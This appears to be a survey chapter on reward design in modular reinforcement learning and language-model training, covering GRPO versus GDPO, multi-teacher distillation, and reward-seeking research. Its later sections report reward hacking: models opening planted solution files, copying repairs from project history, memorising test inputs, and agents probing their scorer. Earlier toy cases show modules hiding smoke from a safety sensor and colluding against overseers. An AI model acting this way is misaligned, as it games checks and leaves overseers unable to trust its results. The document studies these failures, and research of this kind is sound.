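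Separate rewards can also protect honesty. Suppose a robot cleans the house and answers its owner's questions about the day. If the part that answers is rewarded for a finished cleaning job, it may do better by not mentioning a broken vase. Rewarding it for accurate answers instead removes that incentive. But the cleaning part still does better if the owner never finds out, so it might learn to push the pieces under the sofa, where the part that answers cannot see them.

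A module can do this without representing that it is deceiving another. Suppose a cooking module earns 1 for a finished meal, and a safety module turns off the stove whenever a sensor detects smoke. Cooking under the sensor always ends in an interruption, so it earns 0. If the robot carries the pan out to the balcony, it finishes the meal on the sixth step, which is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, with a discount factor of 0.9. A cooking module that uses Sarsa learns from the robot's actual behavior, including interruptions, so it learns to assign a higher value to cooking on the balcony. The safety module relies only on the sensor, which doesn't detect the smoke there, so it doesn't intervene.

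Q-learning avoids this problem. It estimates the kitchen's value as if the cooking module will be free to finish there, so the module has no incentive to move. This illusion of control left an agent motionless between four pieces of fruit, but here it makes the cooking module easier to interrupt. A designer therefore can't choose one learning rule for every case on the grounds that it makes modules cooperate.

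An agent with a single reward has no competing modules, but it would also go to the balcony if its reward penalised the sensor's alarm instead of the smoke. The limited inputs that make a module easy to train also make it easy to get around, so the designer of a modular agent has one more way to make this mistake.

The opposite danger is that the modules cooperate against the people in charge. Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent this among AI systems that answer questions by using many different systems, having some criticise the others' answers, and giving them no memory of earlier rounds. He thinks collusion is more likely among a few participants who share a history and can all observe each other's repeated actions. The modules inside one agent fit this description fairly well. Tables of Q-values for food and wolves are too simple to collude, but Drexler's argument would not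 apply to capable modules in the same body.

### Whether a reward becomes a goal

These arguments all assume that an agent ends up pursuing its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that this normally happens. His argument concerns methods that adjust a neural network's policy directly, without a model of the world, but he expects its main lessons to apply more widely.

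Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those were about rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it. On this view, a reward is a tool for shaping behaviour and doesn't express how good an outcome is.

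One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as binning rubbish. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that want to do so. Another objection is based on proofs that learning converges on the policy with the highest reward. These proofs assume that the agent keeps trying everything, and Turner points out that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

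Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gives a better objection in the comments. Whenever the two differ, a policy of choosing whatever seems likely to be rewarded will outscore a policy of doing the task, so he expects training to favour it over time. Steven Byrnes replies that the two may hardly differ early in training, so an agent could come to care about the task then and later avoid situations that would change what it cares about. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if reward and task differ only in rare and extreme cases, such as seizing the button, but less plausible if they always differ slightly, as when an agent can nearly always do a little better by working out what a human judge will like.

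Later evidence supports Christiano and Finnveden for at least one system. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the program that grades the model's work rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task.

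| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that trained agents will care mainly about their tasks. It does not refute Turner completely, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and because Turner had said that he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models.

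If Turner is right, a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the correct goal, whether the agent is a single learner or a module. His argument applies least to the rabbit's modules, which choose actions by looking up estimates of future reward in a table. The problem may be smaller for narrow modules, for two reasons. First, a robot that always bins rubbish in a blue room might learn to seek blue walls, which a module can't do if it receives no information about walls. Second, Turner suggests that training on a broad range of tasks could strengthen the pursuit of reward itself, because reward is what all the tasks have in common. This would matter less for a module that trains on only one task.

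The problem may return in an arbitrator trained on a reward for the whole agent. A modular agent also contains more learners, any of which could acquire the wrong goal. On balance, Turner's point counts against both approaches, but somewhat less against modules with few inputs and simple tasks.

### How much each module counts

A designer with five concerns needs four exchange rates, whether the concerns are terms in one reward function or separate modules. A single function lists the rewards together, so anyone who reads that picking up dirt earns 1 and putting out a fire earns 5 can see that one fire is worth five pieces of dirt, and can object if that seems wrong. The exchange rate is easy to miss when the rewards are in separate modules, as it was for the rabbit's meals and deaths.

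An arbitrator with its own reward doesn't need the modules' rewards to be on the same scale, and the best argument for modules may be that this reward can be cruder than a single learner's. A rabbit that learned only from how long it survived would get almost no guidance on where to step. An arbitrator with two trained modules only has to learn which one to follow, so a rare and simple signal might be enough. The modules' rewards would then provide the guidance, and the reward for the whole agent would only have to define success. The evidence so far is mixed. Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator did well with a very simple reward, but it learned slowly and did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

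| Problem | Single reward | Separate module rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Defining success at one task | The definition must also work alongside all the others | Easier, and the designer can test it alone |
| Forgotten concerns | An overall judgement can cover them | Only an arbitrator with an overall reward can cover them |
| Rewarding a means | Tempting when success is rare | Common, because checkable tasks are often means |
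| Trade-offs | Visible in one function | Hidden in the modules' scales, or left to an arbitrator |
| Tracing a fault | Hard, because the learned values are mixed | Easy within a module, hard between modules |
| Adding a concern later | The agent relearns its values | The designer trains one module and sets its scale |
| Internal conflict | None | Modules may stall or get around each other |

Whether module rewards are easier to specify correctly depends mostly on how often a single decision affects more than one module's goal. A robot that vacuums at night and waters plants in the morning rarely has to trade one job against the other, so its designer gets the benefits of narrow rewards with little extra work. For a car in traffic, nearly every decision affects both speed and safety. Each module's reward may be easy to write, but most of the designer's effort will go into deciding how much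 speed to give up for safety, and the only way to test that tradeoff is to run the modules together.

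## Separate rewards in the training of language models

A language model usually works on one kind of task at a time, like the robot that vacuums at night and waters plants in the morning. One person asks it to solve an equation and another to repair a program, so the two goals rarely compete over the same answer. This lets developers reward each kind of task separately. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next *token* (a word or part of a word) is the action. The model usually receives a reward only when the answer is complete.

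### A grader for each kind of task

The Chinese technology company Xiaomi describes the graders for one of its models in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

| Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Repairing real software | Whether the program passes its tests |
| Mathematics and logic | Whether the answer matches a known solution, according to programs and a second language model |
| Building a web page | How the page looks and works in a video recording, according to a model that can process video |
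| Helpfulness and safety | How well the answer meets a written list of criteria (a *rubric*), according to a second language model |

Open-ended questions are the hardest to grade because there is no correct answer to compare with. Developers have traditionally asked people to judge answers and trained a *preference model* to predict those judgements as a single number. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the preference model with rubrics that the language model applies to its own answers during training. DeepSeek reports that this method scores answers very robustly with few human annotations. But a model that grades its own answers might overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

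Developers can use several graders in three ways:

- In *mixed training*, one network practises every task, and the grader for that task scores each answer.
- With *combined scores*, several graders score the same answer, and the network learns from the total.
- In *specialist training*, developers train a separate copy of the network on each group of tasks, then merge the copies into one model.

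An agent trained on a mix of tasks has a single reward, because one reward function can apply different rules to different questions. Differences in scale between graders matter little if the algorithm compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, as the most common algorithm does. But the tasks still share a network, and Xiaomi describes a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse.

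### Several scores for one answer

A correct answer can still be too long, badly formatted or hard to read, so developers add rewards to prevent such faults. DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero, which was trained without a reward for keeping to one language, mixed languages in its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that the mostly Chinese and English training data may have been the cause.

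The common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and compute the advantage from the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that a widely varying reward can then dominate the total, even if the designer meant the others to matter.

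Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose calculating a separate advantage for each reward and adding up the advantages instead. Their team, at the chip company Nvidia, tested this on a model learning to use software tools. It could earn between −3 and 3 for a correct request to a tool and 0 or 1 for the right format. Three answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total reward | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
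|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.93 | −0.15 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −2 | −1.06 | −0.42 |

GRPO favours answer A because correctness has the wider range, while GDPO favours B. (GDPO also rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which doesn't change their order.) Multiplying every correctness score by 10 would change the GRPO column but not the GDPO column.

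Separate normalisation is an improvement if the wider range was an accident. If the designer gave correctness a wider range because it matters more, GDPO removes that emphasis, and the designer has to restore it with a weight. Separate normalisation also exaggerates small differences, as did the arbitrator that rescaled its modules' Q-values. In a group of two answers, correctness scores of 2.9 and 3 produce the same advantages as scores of −3 and 3.

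GRPO also loses information when the rewards have the same scale. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the first answer earns neither reward. Under GRPO, the second answer's advantage is 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Under GDPO, it is 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. With equal weights, neither method learns anything from a group of three answers where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The totals are equal, so GRPO's advantages are all zero, and GDPO's separate advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel out. Liu and colleagues, however, claim that GDPO has a benefit in this case.

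In the experiments, GDPO usually did better:

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition maths: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Competition maths: answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The tool results are averages over five runs with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The maths results are for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, an American competition, after training with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. GRPO shortened the answers but lowered accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, while GDPO lowered it only slightly. The differences between the two methods were often smaller on other maths tests, and GRPO sometimes did slightly better.

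Normalisation doesn't stop a model from optimising the easier reward first. With both methods, the small maths model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. In a larger model, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this rule and GDPO, the larger model's AIME accuracy was 57.7 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent under the original length reward and 55.4 per cent before training. More answers exceeded the limit, 12.3 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, as a designer who puts correctness first should expect.

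### Merging specialists into one model

To build MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi first trained a general model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to produce specialists in areas such as coding, web search, mathematics and safety. The coding specialist trained on about 120,000 tasks and received a reward for passing tests.

Xiaomi calls its merging method *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The model that will become the final product, the *student*, writes its own answer to a question. The specialist for that subject acts as the *teacher* and supplies the probability that it would have chosen each token at that point. The student's reward for each token is

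log (teacher's probability / student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the reward is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10, and the student becomes more likely to choose that token. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student gave it 0.5, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.30. The average reward cannot exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

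The teacher scores every token, so the student gets much more detailed feedback than it would from a test suite, which gives one score for a whole program. By default, Xiaomi adds a weighted advantage based on the graders' scores, so that the student also learns from the final result.

| Benchmark | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
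| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the 12 benchmarks that Xiaomi reports. But Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is too strong. In web search, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and merging made the student worse than that version.

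These figures compare the student with its teachers, not with a single network trained on every grader at once, so they don't show that separate training is better. But for V4, DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with more than ten specialists and a similar merging method, which it says avoids the loss of performance that mixed training often causes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes merging twelve specialists, and *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five that work with images and text, each the best in its own area and weaker than others elsewhere. That several teams use the method suggests that it works well in practice, but a controlled comparison would be stronger evidence.

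### No arbitrator left to inspect

In modular reinforcement learning, the modules still exist when the agent acts, so a researcher could see how much each ghost and pellet contributed to the Ms. Pac-Man agent's move. A merged language model is a single network, with no separate values for coding and safety and no arbitrator to weigh them. If it agrees to a request that the safety specialist would have refused, its developers can't trace the decision to a particular module. They could give the same request to the original specialists, but the merged model may have learned to behave differently from all of them.

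Any conflicts have to be settled during training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the decisions involved: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what to do when teachers' behaviours conflict. Xiaomi and the developers of Solar Open 2 assign each question to one teacher. This is simple when a question clearly belongs to one subject. But a request for a program that breaks into computers concerns both coding and safety, and if it goes to the coding teacher, the safety teacher gives the student no guidance on it.

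DeepSeek's formula instead adds up the student's weighted distances from all the teachers. Suppose two teachers have equal weight, and one agrees to a request with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Taken literally, the formula makes the best student agree half the time, which matches neither teacher. DeepSeek intends the student to follow whichever teacher is relevant to the task, so the result depends on how well training matches teachers to questions.

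The specialists can also learn more than the rabbit's modules could. The Find Food module had no information about the wolf, whereas a coding specialist is a complete language model. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved results in mathematics and general reasoning. A bad habit learned from the coding grader might spread to other tasks in the same way.

### Whether narrow graders prevent specification gaming

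Models can game even a narrow reward that anyone can check, such as a test suite. In SWE-Bench, a model gets a copy of a real software project and has to fix a fault in it. Xiaomi confirmed other researchers' finding that some official copies still contained later versions of the project, including the correct repair. A model could look up the repair, pass the tests and earn the reward without solving the problem. To measure how often a model tried this, Xiaomi counted the commands that searched a project's history during a training run with Qwen3-32B.

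Xiaomi then corrected its own training tasks and says that repeated checks found no reward hacking in MiMo-V2-Flash. These checks counted known commands, so they could not detect a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

Merging could also preserve a shortcut that a specialist learned from a flawed reward, even after developers repair the grader. The developers of Solar Open 2 consider it largely redundant to use the specialists' original rewards again during merging, because each specialist's behaviour already reflects its reward. By the same reasoning, that behaviour also reflects any flaw in the reward, so a student that copies a cheating specialist may learn to cheat too.

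Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often finished models take shortcuts. They placed the solution and tests for each of 89 programming tasks in a folder the model could open, and automatically recorded any access to those files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 per cent of tasks when it had no warning. The rate fell to 15.9 per cent when the instructions warned of a possible vulnerability and told the model to avoid it, and to zero when they specifically ruled out opening solution or test files. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8 per cent) than without it (47.7 per cent). It still read the folder in 16.3 per cent of tasks when specifically told not to.

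Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition, since a designer can't forbid a shortcut they don't know about. It is also a fairer test than giving no warning, because a note in the folder described the files but did not forbid reading them, and a model without a warning might have thought it was allowed to. In one case without a warning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it.

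The rates are lower bounds on reward hacking in these tasks, because the method detects only the planted shortcuts. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Four of the same models cheated in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the only way to pass is to violate the instructions, but in at most 2 per cent on EvilGenie. None of these results shows which training reward, if any, taught the models to cheat.

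Models may also investigate the grader itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Even without cheating, an agent can also pass narrow tests with a program that fails when its features are used together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database, with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps tended to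 occur in the largest programs, though the relationship was loose.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That description fits an agent that wrote 2,900 lines of code to memorise the test inputs, but it fits less well if an agent built each feature honestly and then made mistakes in connecting them. In both cases, the program can pass every narrow test and still not work as a whole, so the designer also needs tests that use the features together.
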